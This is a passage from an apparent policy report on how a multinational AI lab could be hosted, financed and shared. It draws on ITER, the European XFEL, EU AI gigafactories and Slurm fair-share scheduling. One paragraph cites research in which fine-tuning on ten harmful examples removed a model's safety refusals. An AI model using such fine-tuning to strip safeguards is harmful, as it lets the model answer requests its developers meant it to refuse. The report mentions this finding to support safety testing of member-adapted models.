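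A host may also have to cover a funding shortfall. The European XFEL's founders capped construction costs at €1,082 million in 2005 prices, but the pledges in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Bekanntmachung des Übereinkommens über den Bau und Betrieb einer Europäischen Freie-Elektronen-Röntgenlaseranlage* (2014) add up to only €1,036 million. Germany was to pay 54% and Russia 23%, according to DESY's *The European XFEL GmbH*. European XFEL (2026) reports that they ended up paying 57% and 26%.

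Sweden promised the neutron source €645 million, more than three times as much as Germany, whose economy is several times larger. The two hosts pay about 97% of their construction share in cash, while the other members deliver about 70% of theirs in kind, according to a presentation by the European Spallation Source. The hosts therefore provide most of the money that the project can spend freely. Their share falls once the source is operating, because members split the running costs according to use. Over construction and 40 years of operation at the planned €140 million a year, the two hosts would together pay about 23% of the total.

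An AI lab has no comparable cheap phase after construction, because it has to keep replacing its chips. Suppose C hosts all five gigawatts of the five-member lab. If C paid 47.5% of the whole computing bill, it would owe about $21 billion a year instead of $5 billion. If the premium applied only to buildings, power equipment and cooling, C would owe about $8.5 billion. In the earlier model the lab is worth $10 billion a year to C, so C could accept paying $8.5 billion but would need large additional benefits to accept paying $21 billion.

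### What the host gives and gains

The ITER treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), requires the host to provide free land, water, roads wide enough for the largest parts, and an international school for staff's children. The host must also bring power lines to the site that can deliver 120 megawatts continuously and 500 megawatts in pulses. A one-gigawatt AI data centre needs more than eight times as much continuous power, so the grid connection would be a far larger contribution than the land.

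Tax relief can be worth even more. A 20% sales tax on the $24 billion of servers and network equipment in a one-gigawatt centre would come to $4.8 billion, enough to pay for its electricity for eight years. Companies can usually reclaim such a tax, but a research lab that sells little may not be able to. ITER and the neutron source are exempt on official purchases. If the company that runs the European XFEL cannot reclaim part of the tax, the country that levies it bears that part. An exemption costs the host little if the lab would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

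In return, hosts gain work for their people and companies. About 1,250 staff and 2,500 to 3,000 contractors' employees work for ITER, according to Agence ITER France's *Plénière d’ouverture* (2026). The regional authority Métropole Aix-Marseille-Provence (2025) puts French firms' share of ITER contracts at 78%, though their share of the value may differ. A data centre creates similar construction work but probably needs only a few hundred permanent staff per gigawatt once it is finished. The main benefits to the host are more likely to be priority access to computing time and physical control of the machines.

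Reactors and accelerators also leave the host with a cleanup bill. ITER will build up a fund for this and hand it to France with the site. At the European XFEL, Germany must pay any dismantling costs above two years' operating budget. The statutes of the European Spallation Source (2021) set the threshold in Lund at three years' budget, about €420 million, which is well above the estimated dismantling cost of €177 million. A closed data centre, by contrast, leaves behind usable buildings and a valuable grid connection. The lab's treaty should settle whether the host has to pay the other members for them.

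### Electricity prices and connection times

Average wholesale electricity prices in 2025 were roughly €40 per megawatt-hour in Finland, €60 in France and €90 in Germany, before grid fees and taxes. A one-gigawatt centre uses about seven million megawatt-hours a year, so at these prices its electricity would cost about €350 million a year more in Germany than in Finland. That difference is only about 5% of the centre's total yearly cost.

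The wait for a grid connection matters much more than the price of electricity. In 2025, large new sites around Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam and Dublin often faced waits of seven to ten years, and some in northern Virginia faced waits of up to seven. Waits tend to be shorter away from these hubs, and France has set aside sites near strong parts of its grid. If a finished one-gigawatt centre stood idle for a year, the lab would lose about $7.6 billion in interest and equipment life, nearly thirteen times the yearly electricity bill. If the host allowed gas turbines, the lab would do better to generate its own power at twice the usual price than to wait two years for a cheap connection.

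Permits can cause delays even after construction has started. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator declined to let ITER begin an irreversible step in its assembly (Perrier, *Tokamak assembly hold point*, 2022). ITER could not weld the first two sections of its vacuum vessel together until it had answered questions about radiation shielding and the concrete slab under the building (World Nuclear News, *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*). The regulator was more accommodating in 2026, when it agreed to exempt the vessel from pressure-equipment rules that did not suit it (Nuclear News, *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, 2026).

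Nothing suggests that France used the regulator to put pressure on its partners. But the treaty requires ITER to obey the host's safety and licensing laws, and a less friendly government could use similar rules to delay a data centre without openly breaking its commitments.

### When the host controls what others paid for

If C hosted all five gigawatts and paid its normal 8.3% of the $190 billion up-front cost, the other members would own about $174 billion of property there. C could seize it, cut off the electricity, or give its own ministries priority in using the chips. It could also copy the model weights, and the others might never find out.

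This risk can outweigh any saving on electricity. If there is a 2% chance each year that the host takes everything, the expected loss in the first year is $3.8 billion, while free electricity for all five gigawatts would save $3 billion. Nobody can measure such a probability well, but a small difference in trust between two hosts matters more than a large difference in their electricity prices.

Scientific facilities provide little evidence about this risk, because a host has little to gain by seizing them. A government that took over ITER would own an unfinished reactor and lose the partners who supply its parts. A frontier model, however, could be useful to both the host's army and its companies. The premiums may also be a poor guide to what the host of an AI lab would pay. Governments competed to host scientific facilities for jobs and prestige. They might pay much more for control of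 an AI lab, or demand payment from the other members for the strain on their grid.

The European XFEL shows how exposed a partner outside the host country can be. The facility suspended its cooperation with Russian institutions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia had paid 26% of the construction costs but could not remove its share of the accelerator.

A closer comparison comes from the chip industry, where the Dutch government used an emergency law in September 2025 to gain power over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which disrupted supplies to carmakers, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Even a government with a strong legal tradition may intervene in a company it considers strategically important. China could respond effectively because it controlled another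 part of the same supply chain.

### Immunity under treaty

Governments can promise not to interfere with a joint organisation's property. The ITER Organization's *Agreement on the privileges and immunities* makes ITER's buildings inviolable and protects its assets from requisition, confiscation and expropriation. The UK government's newer *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (2024) also rules out freezing assets, and covers seizure by legislation as well as by courts and ministers. A joint lab would need this wider wording, since a parliament could otherwise pass a law to take its chips.

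The ITER agreement has weaknesses that a joint lab should avoid. Members who disagree about its meaning must consult each other, but they don't have to accept a judge's or arbitrator's decision. The agreement also allows national export controls, so under similar terms a host might be able to stop the lab from moving its chips abroad. The United States belongs to ITER but has not joined this agreement.

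The European XFEL, by contrast, is a company under German law. Its convention grants it no immunity, but any member can take a dispute to binding arbitration. A lab could combine ITER's immunity with the XFEL's arbitration. It should also copy the ITER rule that other members may leave after ten years but the host may not. At the European XFEL, Germany, the host, can withdraw on three years' notice like any other member.

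Giving the lab legal immunity can make its borrowing more expensive. Lenders accept chips as security because they can take them if the borrower stops paying, and full immunity would prevent that. If immunity raised the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by one percentage point, the lab would pay another $1 billion a year. The lab could waive its immunity for lenders alone, since ITER's agreement offers a precedent for waivers in particular cases. Even with immunity in place, a host could break the treaty and seize the machines, because they would be on its territory.

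### Shared shut-off rights and split custody

The lab could make stolen chips less useful by setting them to stop working unless they regularly receive a signed permission, each approved by any three of the five members. If a host seized the site, the chips would soon stop working unless its engineers found a way around the lock, and they would have physical access to the hardware and plenty of time to try. The lock also would not stop a host from cutting the power.

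Shared shut-off rights create a new danger, because members could use them as a threat or trigger them by mistake. A day's stoppage across five gigawatts would waste about $115 million. If the lab needed every member's permission to run, E alone could stop the whole lab. If stopping it took three members, any three could do so, including C, D and E, which together pay a sixth of the bill.

The members could protect stored weights in a similar way, by encrypting them and splitting the key so that any three members together can unlock them. This costs little and works well for copies in storage, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Some chips can shield the decrypted weights from whoever operates the building, though a government with physical access might still break the protection.

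A stricter method would put half of the model in one country and half in another, so that neither host held all the weights. The two halves would have to exchange data for roughly every word of an answer. If they were 1,500 kilometres apart, each exchange would take at least 15 milliseconds, and a 1,000-word answer would take 15 seconds longer. The chips could work on other answers in the meantime, but users would notice the delay, and training would also be slower.

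Split custody also makes the lab easier to disrupt, since either host can stop the model by withholding its half. If each member held a complete copy, no host could deprive the others of the model, but a thief would have five places to steal it from. The members therefore need to decide which they fear more, losing access or a leak.

### One site or several

The Square Kilometre Array, a radio observatory, has its dishes for middle and high frequencies in South Africa and its antennas for low frequencies in Australia (Barradas 2026, *Square Kilometre Array (SKA) project*). Its headquarters are in Britain. Each telescope host has four facilities, including a supercomputer centre, according to SKAO, which runs the observatory. Each host also needs about 150 operating staff (Taylor 2023). The observatory pays for some duplication, but it loses little by separating its two telescopes because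 they do different jobs. An AI lab would lose much more by splitting one training run between countries.

Spreading the lab's equipment across several countries protects it mainly by giving each host less reason to seize it. With five equal sites in five countries, each host could take only a fifth of the machines, and would risk losing its access to the rest. If the chance of seizure at each site stayed at 2% a year, the lab would still expect to lose 2% of its equipment a year, the same as with a single site at that risk. It would be more likely to lose something, but very unlikely to lose everything.

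The five-member lab could divide its sites by type of work, keeping research in one country and running its models in two others. In the earlier budget, research takes about three of the five gigawatts and running models about two, so the two smaller sites would have about a gigawatt each. If they cost 5% more per gigawatt because of extra staff and security, the lab would pay about $0.85 billion more a year. The most it could lose to one host would fall from $190 billion to $114 billion, and it could keep running its models while it rebuilt. A five-gigawatt lab would probably need several sites anyway, since no existing AI site is nearly that large.

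The choice of host for the main site also depends on who controls the chips. One proposal would place half of a joint lab's computing power in the United States, which already controls exports of the leading chips. A has the same control in the five-member lab. If A also hosted the main site, it could cut the others off from both the existing machines and their replacements. If B hosted it, B could cut off the electricity, but A could refuse to license the next generation of chips, so both would have a reason to keep the agreement.

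## Combining public money with private and sovereign-fund capital

The five-member lab could not cover the $190 billion up-front cost of its data centres from one year's dues. Private investors and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, could supply part of the money. They would want a return, and some would want a say in how the lab uses its models.

### What governments can offer investors

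Governments could support a $30 billion site with $10 billion in several ways. If they give a grant, investors pay the other $20 billion and own the whole site. If they buy equity, they own a third of the shares. They can also provide that third as first-loss capital, which absorbs losses before the other investors lose anything. With a loan guarantee, a bank lends the $10 billion and the governments repay whatever the site can't. Governments can also order $10 billion of computing time and pay as they receive it, but investors then have to finance all $30 billion themselves.

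The table shows gains and losses in billions of dollars if the site ends up worth $45 billion or $6 billion. It ignores interest and assumes that the computing time is worth what the governments pay for it, and that the failed site never delivers any computing time.

| Instrument | Governments, success | Investors, success | Governments, failure | Investors, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | −10 | +25 | −10 | −14 |
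| Equity | +5 | +10 | −8 | −16 |
| First-loss capital | +5 | +10 | −10 | −14 |
| Loan guarantee | 0 | +15 | −4 | −20 |
| Advance purchase | 0 | +15 | 0 | −24 |

First-loss capital protects investors as well as a grant does, but it also gives the governments a share of any gain. A guarantee costs nothing at first, but the governments lose money if the project fails and get no share of the gain if it succeeds. The United States guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra and lost nearly all of it when the company went bankrupt in 2011. It also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid early in 2013, so the government earned only interest while Tesla's shareholders kept the gains. In August 2025, it instead took about a tenth of Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion of promised grants and other awards.

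### Buying computing time from Europe's gigafactories

The European Union chose advance purchase for its AI gigafactories. Its call of 30 July 2026 covers up to seven sites, offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money, and aims to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. EU law also allowed governments to pay directly for part of the equipment, but the call did not use that option, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

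EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require a winning group of companies to open its site and pass a technical audit before it is paid. The EU and national governments then pay for their purchases in instalments over five years, at prices agreed in advance. The companies cover construction and running costs. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match them.

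| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening (in H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU purchases, first phase | €100 million each | €200 million each |
| EU purchases, second phase | up to €400 million each | up to €800 million each |

Only the first phase's funding was firm at the launch. It consists of €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from national governments, together about a fifth of the advertised €10 billion. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its 2028 to 2034 budget, which has not yet been adopted. Bidders must nevertheless commit to a plan for reaching full size.

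The firm order for a large site is €400 million, counting the national share. If the companies' capital costs 10% a year and the governments pay at the end of each year, the order is worth only about €260 million at signing. EuroHPC JU estimates that a complete site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The order therefore covers little of that cost, but it can help the companies borrow, because banks lend more readily against income that a government has already promised.

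The 17% limit may also keep the total well below €10 billion. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large site would need €5.9 billion of computing equipment. The tender requires 150 megawatts for such a site, and the servers and networking for that capacity would cost about €3.2 billion at Epoch AI's prices. The EU could then buy only about €540 million of computing time. For all seven sites to receive the maximum, the companies would have to spend €29 billion on computing equipment, nearly all of the €30 billion that the EU hopes to see invested. They would still have to pay for the buildings.

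An advance purchase can also contain a hidden subsidy. Bidders quote an hourly price for each type of chip, fixed for the whole contract. If the value of computing time falls 30% a year, as assumed earlier, governments that start at the market price will pay for five years at full price and receive computing time worth 2.8 years at that price. The other 44% of the payment is a subsidy. EuroHPC JU asks for large discounts in return for the long commitment, and a discount of about 45% would cancel the subsidy.

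Under these terms, the companies promise only their best efforts to provide a single large block of chips for training a big model. Other customers will use the same site, so a joint lab relying on such contracts could not be sure of starting a training run on time.

### What bidders have done since the launch

Interest in the EU's AI gigafactories looked strong before companies saw the terms. In June 2025, the EU received 76 non-binding proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025).

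The governments themselves then caused part of the delay. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that countries could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. The deadline for large sites was 3 December (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Governments could also use grants from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but only if they transferred them by 31 August 2026, a month after the call opened (Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026)). The industry body EAIF (2026) had warned in March that such tight timetables could shut some countries out.

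Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton intend to bid together for an AI gigafactory spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Portugal is backing a site at Sines, a deep-water port, with up to €200 million for computing time (The Portugal Brief, 2026, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*). The German cloud company Polarise also plans to join a bid (Polarise, 2026).

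Deutsche Telekom has been more cautious. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, has set conditions for bidding because he expects the tender to leave too much capacity unused, according to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*. The company is spending nearly €250 million to expand its AI data centre in Munich, where the first stage sold out. Telekom is evidently willing to invest where it has customers, but a public order for a small part of a much larger site may not make up for a lack of them.

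### Gulf funds in American AI companies

Sovereign wealth funds can make larger investments than most private investors, and Gulf states' funds have put billions of dollars into American AI.

| Date | Venture | Fund | Sum | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | reportedly about $7 billion | Equity in the joint venture |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | part of a $13 billion round | Minority shares |
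| February 2026 | Anthropic | MGX | part of a $30 billion round | Minority shares |
| February 2026 | xAI | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | $3 billion | Minority shares, later exchanged for SpaceX shares |

Humain is a company owned by Saudi Arabia's wealth fund. The AI companies have not announced that any of these investors may copy or direct their models. In Stargate, SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, which left MGX as a financial partner.

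The Gulf states have obtained more through separate agreements. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. The local company G42 is building it, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres in return. In November 2025, the American government approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Both states put money into American AI while seeking access to American chips, though it would be hard to prove that the investments led to the approvals. A joint lab that takes money from a wealth fund should expect the fund's government to ask for more than dividends.

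Wealth funds also give governments an alternative to paying dues. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and, five months later, at $350 billion, not counting the new investment. A government that had bought shares in September would have nearly doubled its money on paper and could eventually sell the shares, whereas dues to a treaty organisation can't gain value or be sold. A joint lab would have to offer what a small shareholder can't get, such as guaranteed access to the models or a vote on their use.

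Governments outside the Gulf have already partnered with these funds. In 2025 MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the AI developer Mistral and Nvidia announced plans for a large AI campus near Paris. A proposal called open global investment would go further by letting governments and private investors around the world buy shares in a leading AI company.

### Gifts for CERN's next collider

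In December 2025, private donors pledged about €860 million towards the Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider. The donors include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, a fund set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel. CERN (2025) says this is the first time private donors have agreed to support one of its flagship projects.

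The pledges are conditional. CERN calls them "potential contributions", and its Council expects to decide around 2028 whether to build the collider, which would start operating in the mid-2040s. The first stage would cost roughly 15 billion Swiss francs, of which the pledges would cover about a twentieth. Their main value may be political, because CERN can show its member states that some money is already promised when it asks them to contribute.

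Gifts are the easiest private money to reconcile with a public mission, because donors give up any claim to profit. But gift money is scarce at this scale, and €860 million would run the five-member lab for about six days. Donors may also have less reason to give to an AI lab than to a collider if they could profit from buying shares in a similar project.

### Who earns the return

Suppose governments put $10 billion and private investors $20 billion into a venture that earns 8% a year, or $2.4 billion. If the investors require 12% on their $20 billion, they take all $2.4 billion and the governments earn nothing. For any overall return r, the governments earn

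public return = (30 × r − 20 × 12%) ÷ 10.

If the overall return r rises to 10%, the governments earn 6%. If it falls to 6%, the investors are owed $0.6 billion more than the venture earns, and the governments have to pay the difference or let the investors receive less than they are owed. Each percentage point change in r changes the governments' return by three points, so they carry much of the risk even though they supply only a third of the capital.

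The governments could instead borrow the $20 billion themselves. At 4% interest, that would cost $0.8 billion a year and leave them with $1.6 billion. Private capital therefore costs them $1.6 billion a year more than borrowing. In exchange, the investors bear part of the losses and may check the plans more carefully than a ministry would. As a rough guide, the extra cost is reasonable if the investors face about an 8% chance each year of losing everything. If the governments also guarantee the investors against losses, they pay the extra cost and still bear the losses themselves.

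Some governments may accept the higher cost because they can't easily borrow more, but a lab needs income before it can pay investors a 12% return. If the five-member lab earned $6 billion a year and paid all of it to investors, it could cover that return on $50 billion of private capital, which is less than one year's budget. Private money is much better suited to a lab that sells its models widely than to one that gives them away.

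### How much private money public money brings in

Governments often justify support for companies by saying it "mobilises" private investment. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) says public funding for the gigafactories is meant to "crowd in" private capital. Officials usually measure the effect with a leverage ratio, which compares the total raised with the public contribution, but the same plan can produce very different ratios.

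| Calculation for the gigafactories | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Private money ÷ all public money | €20 billion ÷ €10 billion = 2 |
| All money ÷ all public money | €30 billion ÷ €10 billion = 3 |
| All money ÷ EU money | €30 billion ÷ €5 billion = 6 |
| All money ÷ EU money committed at the launch | €30 billion ÷ €1 billion = 30 |

The total of €30 billion is itself doubtful because it may count some of the same money twice. The companies have to finance construction first, and the public purchases then help them recover the cost, so the purchases and the private investment may overlap. The word "leverage" can also confuse, since investors use it to mean borrowing. The AI Infrastructure Partnership, whose founders include BlackRock and MGX, aims to turn $30 billion of equity into as much as $100 billion of investment by borrowing. That ratio of more than three has nothing to do with public support.

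These ratios don't measure how much would have been invested without the public money. If a third of the €20 billion would have been invested anyway, the gigafactory programme adds €13.3 billion, or €1.33 per public euro, but if the share is nine-tenths, it adds only €0.20 per public euro.

The European Fund for Strategic Investments, launched in 2015, had €21 billion of guarantees and capital and aimed to generate 15 times that amount, €315 billion, in total investment. In 2019, the European Court of Auditors found that the reported results were overstated in some cases, that some of the fund's support had replaced other public lending, and that some projects could have found finance elsewhere. The Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, estimated that year that each dollar from development banks brought in about 75 cents of private money, and only 37 cents in the poorest countries.

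Other evidence is more favourable. In 2017 the economist Sabrina Howell compared companies that narrowly won American energy research grants with those that narrowly missed out. Companies that won an early grant of about $150,000 were roughly twice as likely to raise venture capital later, and because the two groups were otherwise alike, the grant was probably the cause. But these were young companies testing new technology. Large technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres, so their investors have much less need for the reassurance of a public order.

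For the gigafactories, the answer probably varies by site. Open Future points out that European data centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster. A site that finds such a customer may not need the governments' order, while one that doesn't may need a much larger order, as Telekom's hesitation suggests. The case for public money is strongest when members want a project for reasons other than profit and investors would fund it only with public support.

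### When investors and the mission disagree

Investors lose money when a lab delays releasing a model. If they require a 12% return on $20 billion, each month that the lab holds back a finished model for safety tests costs them about $200 million, and the lab's chips lose value in the meantime. Publishing the weights would cost investors more, since customers could then run the model without paying the lab. A lab whose members want it to go slowly or share widely would face pressure from its investors in every large decision.

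The gigafactory call shows how such a conflict can change a project before it starts. The EU wants to depend less on American technology companies, but investors need large customers. The tender therefore allows big American cloud companies to become major customers, and their services at the sites may not have to meet all of the tender's sovereignty rules. Open Future sees a clear tension between this and the programme's purpose. Bidders must have a plan to broaden their customer base later, though by then the large customers may be hard to replace.

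A lab could cap investors' returns so that they gain nothing from growth beyond a certain point. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it limited its first investors to 100 times their money. But investors would still push for profit until they reached the cap, which at 100 times would be $2 trillion on a $20 billion investment. A lab may also remove its cap when it needs more capital. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that it could cut sharply if OpenAI did not restructure, and OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares that October.

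Non-voting shares give investors a claim on profits without a vote. An Abu Dhabi fund bought about $500 million of these shares in Anthropic from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2024. But investors without votes can still have influence if the lab will need more money from them. In a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was willing to seek purely financial investments from the Gulf, but warned that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give the investors soft power. This is a serious weakness of non-voting shares because frontier labs raise money so often.

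Members could also reserve the right to buy investors out. If the contract sets the price at the original investment plus 12% a year, buying back $20 billion after five years costs about $35 billion. If the price follows the market and the lab's value has grown tenfold, it costs $200 billion. A fixed price is safer for the members, but investors would probably ask for a higher return for giving up the largest gains. With either price, the members would need to raise the money quickly, perhaps while asking the lab to stop earning revenue.

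A veto costs less. In 2025 the American government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it block decisions such as moving the headquarters but entitles it to no profits. Similarly, a public body will have to approve major changes to the gigafactories' ownership, finances or purpose, although the governments are customers and need not own shares (EuroHPC JU). A joint lab could require its members' consent before it releases a model or sells the weights. This would stop investors from forcing a release, but it couldn't make them pay for the next model if they disliked the decision.

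The most promising arrangement may be to let investors own the lab's buildings and power equipment, but not the lab itself. For five gigawatts, that would raise about $70 billion. The investors would receive rent whether or not the lab released a model, so they would have little reason to hurry it. The members would keep control of the models, but they would take on more of the financial risk because they would have to guarantee the rent even in years when the lab earned nothing.

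## Dividing computing time and model access

Members that pay for a lab will expect to use it, and they can't all use the same chips at once. Several shared facilities have had rules for sharing access for decades.

### How EuroHPC divides its supercomputers

EuroHPC splits the cost of each supercomputer between the European Union and the country or group of countries that hosts it. For AI supercomputers, the Union pays at most half of the purchase price and half of the running costs, according to EU Reporter. The Union's share of a machine's computing time is proportional to what it paid, according to ENCCS (2021), which trains and supports supercomputer users in Sweden. That share ranges from 35% on smaller machines to 50% on larger ones, as EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* explains.

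LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, cost a little over €200 million. EuroHPC paid half, Finland a quarter, and a group of other countries the rest. They divide computing time in the same proportions. If LUMI provides 100 million GPU-hours a year, EuroHPC can allocate about 50 million, Finland 25 million, and the other countries 25 million between them.

EuroHPC JU awards most of the Union's half of the computing time by merit, based on a ranking by a committee of scientists. Researchers, companies and public bodies in the EU and associated countries can apply, and they pay nothing if they publish their results. On its regular route, EuroHPC JU grants access for one year at a time and promises to start it within four months of the application deadline. Other routes range from short tests to very large projects, and the governing board approved the latest batch of very large projects in its decisions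 of November 2026.

This combination would suit a joint lab in one respect, because a host is sure of the time it paid for, while a country that hosts nothing can still compete for the Union's half. But the process is slow for AI. If computing time loses 30% of its value each year, it loses 11% during a four-month wait. Scientists would also find it harder to compare a hospital's needs with a defence ministry's than to compare two physics proposals.

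### Tradable shares on the Space Station

The Space Station's partners fixed their shares in advance. Outside the Russian part of the station, NASA has 76.6% of the power, communications and crew time, Japan 12.8%, Europe 8.3% and Canada 2.3%. According to ESA, Europe's share of crew time is about 13 hours a week. Europe also keeps 51% of the space in its own Columbus laboratory and traded the rest for transport on the space shuttle. NASA and ESA (1998) set out their rights in a memorandum under the main treaty.

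A partner can barter or sell time it doesn't need, on terms the two sides settle case by case. This matters because partners owe their share of the operating costs even when they have no experiments to run. But if the new user comes from a country outside the partnership, all the partners have to agree.

A joint lab could copy both rules. For example, it could reserve a quarter of its five gigawatts for members and divide that quarter according to dues under the 40% ceiling.

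| Member | Share of the reserved quarter | Power | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 500 MW | 300,000 |
| B | 40% | 500 MW | 300,000 |
| C | 10% | 125 MW | 75,000 |
| D | 8% | 100 MW | 60,000 |
| E | 2% | 25 MW | 15,000 |

Even E would have about 130 million GPU-hours a year, more than all the EFAI countries together plan to provide. If E had too few AI researchers to use them, it could sell half to C at cost, for about $100 million. The other members would want a say in any sale to outsiders, because E could otherwise rent the lab's chips to a rival developer.

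### Scientific merit at CERN

CERN allocates beam time without regard to what a country pays in membership dues. Committees of scientists judge proposed experiments on their merit and feasibility. The United States is not a member, yet its institutions send nearly 2,000 researchers, more than most member states do. But the institutions in an experiment, including American ones, help build its detector and pay towards its upkeep, partly according to how many scientists they have on it.

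Allocating by merit works well at CERN because everyone in an experiment can analyse the same collision data, and the results are published for all. In an AI lab, computing time used by one team is no longer available to the others. If A's researchers wrote the best proposals and won 70% of the reserved time while A paid 40% of the dues, the other parliaments would soon object. A lab could still award some of its time by merit, particularly for safety research that everyone will be able to read.

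### The fair-share queue

Fixed percentages leave chips idle when a member has nothing to run. Supercomputer centres avoid this by letting anyone use spare capacity and then moving heavy users down the queue. Many of them use Slurm, a free program that decides which waiting job starts next. Its classic fair-share rule is

priority factor = 2^(−usage ÷ share),

where usage is the user's recent part of all the computing done and share is the part it is entitled to. (Newer versions of Slurm use a related ranking by default.) D is entitled to 8%.

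| D's recent usage | Usage ÷ share | Priority factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 8% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16% | 2 | 0.25 |
| 32% | 4 | 0.06 |

If D has used 16%, its factor is 0.25, and a member that has used exactly its share has a factor of 0.5 and goes ahead of D. Slurm gradually gives old usage less weight. With a half-life of two weeks, D's 16% would count as 8% after two weeks if D ran nothing and the others kept the machine busy, returning its factor to 0.5. Centres usually combine this factor with others, such as how long a job has waited.

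The rule works well for thousands of small jobs but fails when one training run needs the whole machine for three months. Such a run would use three years of D's entitlement, or more than twelve years of E's. If D ran it as a single job, the others would wait three months, because Slurm normally lets a job finish once it has started. If D split it into one-day jobs, its recent usage would reach about 50% after two weeks and its factor would fall to 0.01. Everyone else's jobs would then start first, and the run would stall.

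Clearing the machine is also expensive. If jobs can last up to two days, the scheduler has to leave each chip idle for about a day on average while other jobs finish. Across the three gigawatts that the five-member lab uses for research, that wastes about $70 million, though short jobs can fill some of the gaps.

### A common programme first

A frontier lab therefore has to reserve computing time for its main training runs before dividing the rest among its members. The members would agree on a common programme, give it, say, three-quarters of the chips, and share the remaining quarter by percentage. A fair-share queue would again work well for that quarter. CERN already does something similar by running its accelerators on one schedule for all the experiments.

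The members' quarter of computing time would need protection. As the cost of staying at the frontier rises, the lab's managers will want more chips for the common programme, and members with small shares could end up with no computing time of their own. The treaty could set a minimum allocation that managers may reduce only with each affected member's consent.

Members could also lend their time to the programme and take it back later. Since the value of an hour falls by about 30% a year, D should get back 143 hours next year for every 100 it lends now. Trading can also help members run larger projects. If D gave up its 100 megawatts for nine months, it could have 400 megawatts for the other three, enough for a substantial training run of its own. By comparison, the most advanced of the EU's public AI computing sites will have up to 25,000 AI processors, which the European Commission's *Proposal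 for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) describes as enough only for mid-range models.

### Four kinds of access to a finished model

Once the lab has trained a model, it can let members use it in several ways.

| Kind of access | What the member can do | What the member needs | How easily the lab can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Send questions to a model that the lab runs | An internet connection | Immediately |
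| Reserved running capacity | Send a guaranteed volume of questions | A right to part of the lab's chips | Immediately, if the lab controls the chips |
| Fine-tuning rights | Train the model further on its own data | Suitable data and some engineers | Immediately, if the lab stores the result |
| A copy of the weights | Run, study and change the model | Its own chips and strong security | Hardly at all |

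Hosted access is cheapest for the member, but the lab can see the member's queries. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. A foreign ministry might not want to send its drafts to a data centre in another member's territory on those terms.

Reserved capacity protects the members who hold it from congestion. If a crisis makes every government send ten times as many questions, members without a reservation may have to wait. Reserved chips will sometimes stand idle, so the lab should let others use them until the member that reserved them needs them.

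Fine-tuning lets a member adapt the model to its language, laws or armed forces, but it can also undo the lab's safety work. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then answered many requests it had refused before. The lab would want to test each adapted version before a member used it.

Holding a copy of the weights gives a member the most independence, whoever legally owns them. But the copy becomes outdated quickly, so a member that the others later shut out would soon fall behind.

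### Equal access, access by payment and tiers

Under equal access, larger members still benefit more than smaller ones. In the earlier economic model, each member's benefit depends on the size of its economy, so A gains 30 times as much as E from the same AI model. A would also save nothing by giving E a worse AI model.

The lab could instead match access to payment. This makes sense for computing time for running models, because each question uses chips that somebody has to pay for. It makes much less sense for the model, since the lab would be withholding something it could copy for free. If E got each model six months late, and the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, E could by then buy something equivalent for little more than a quarter of the original price and might not join.

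The F-35 fighter programme used tiers. The United States led the aircraft's development and took on eight partners at three levels.

| Level | Partners | Promised payment towards development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | about $2 billion |
| 2 | Italy, Netherlands | about $1 billion and $0.8 billion |
| 3 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Turkey | about $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion each |

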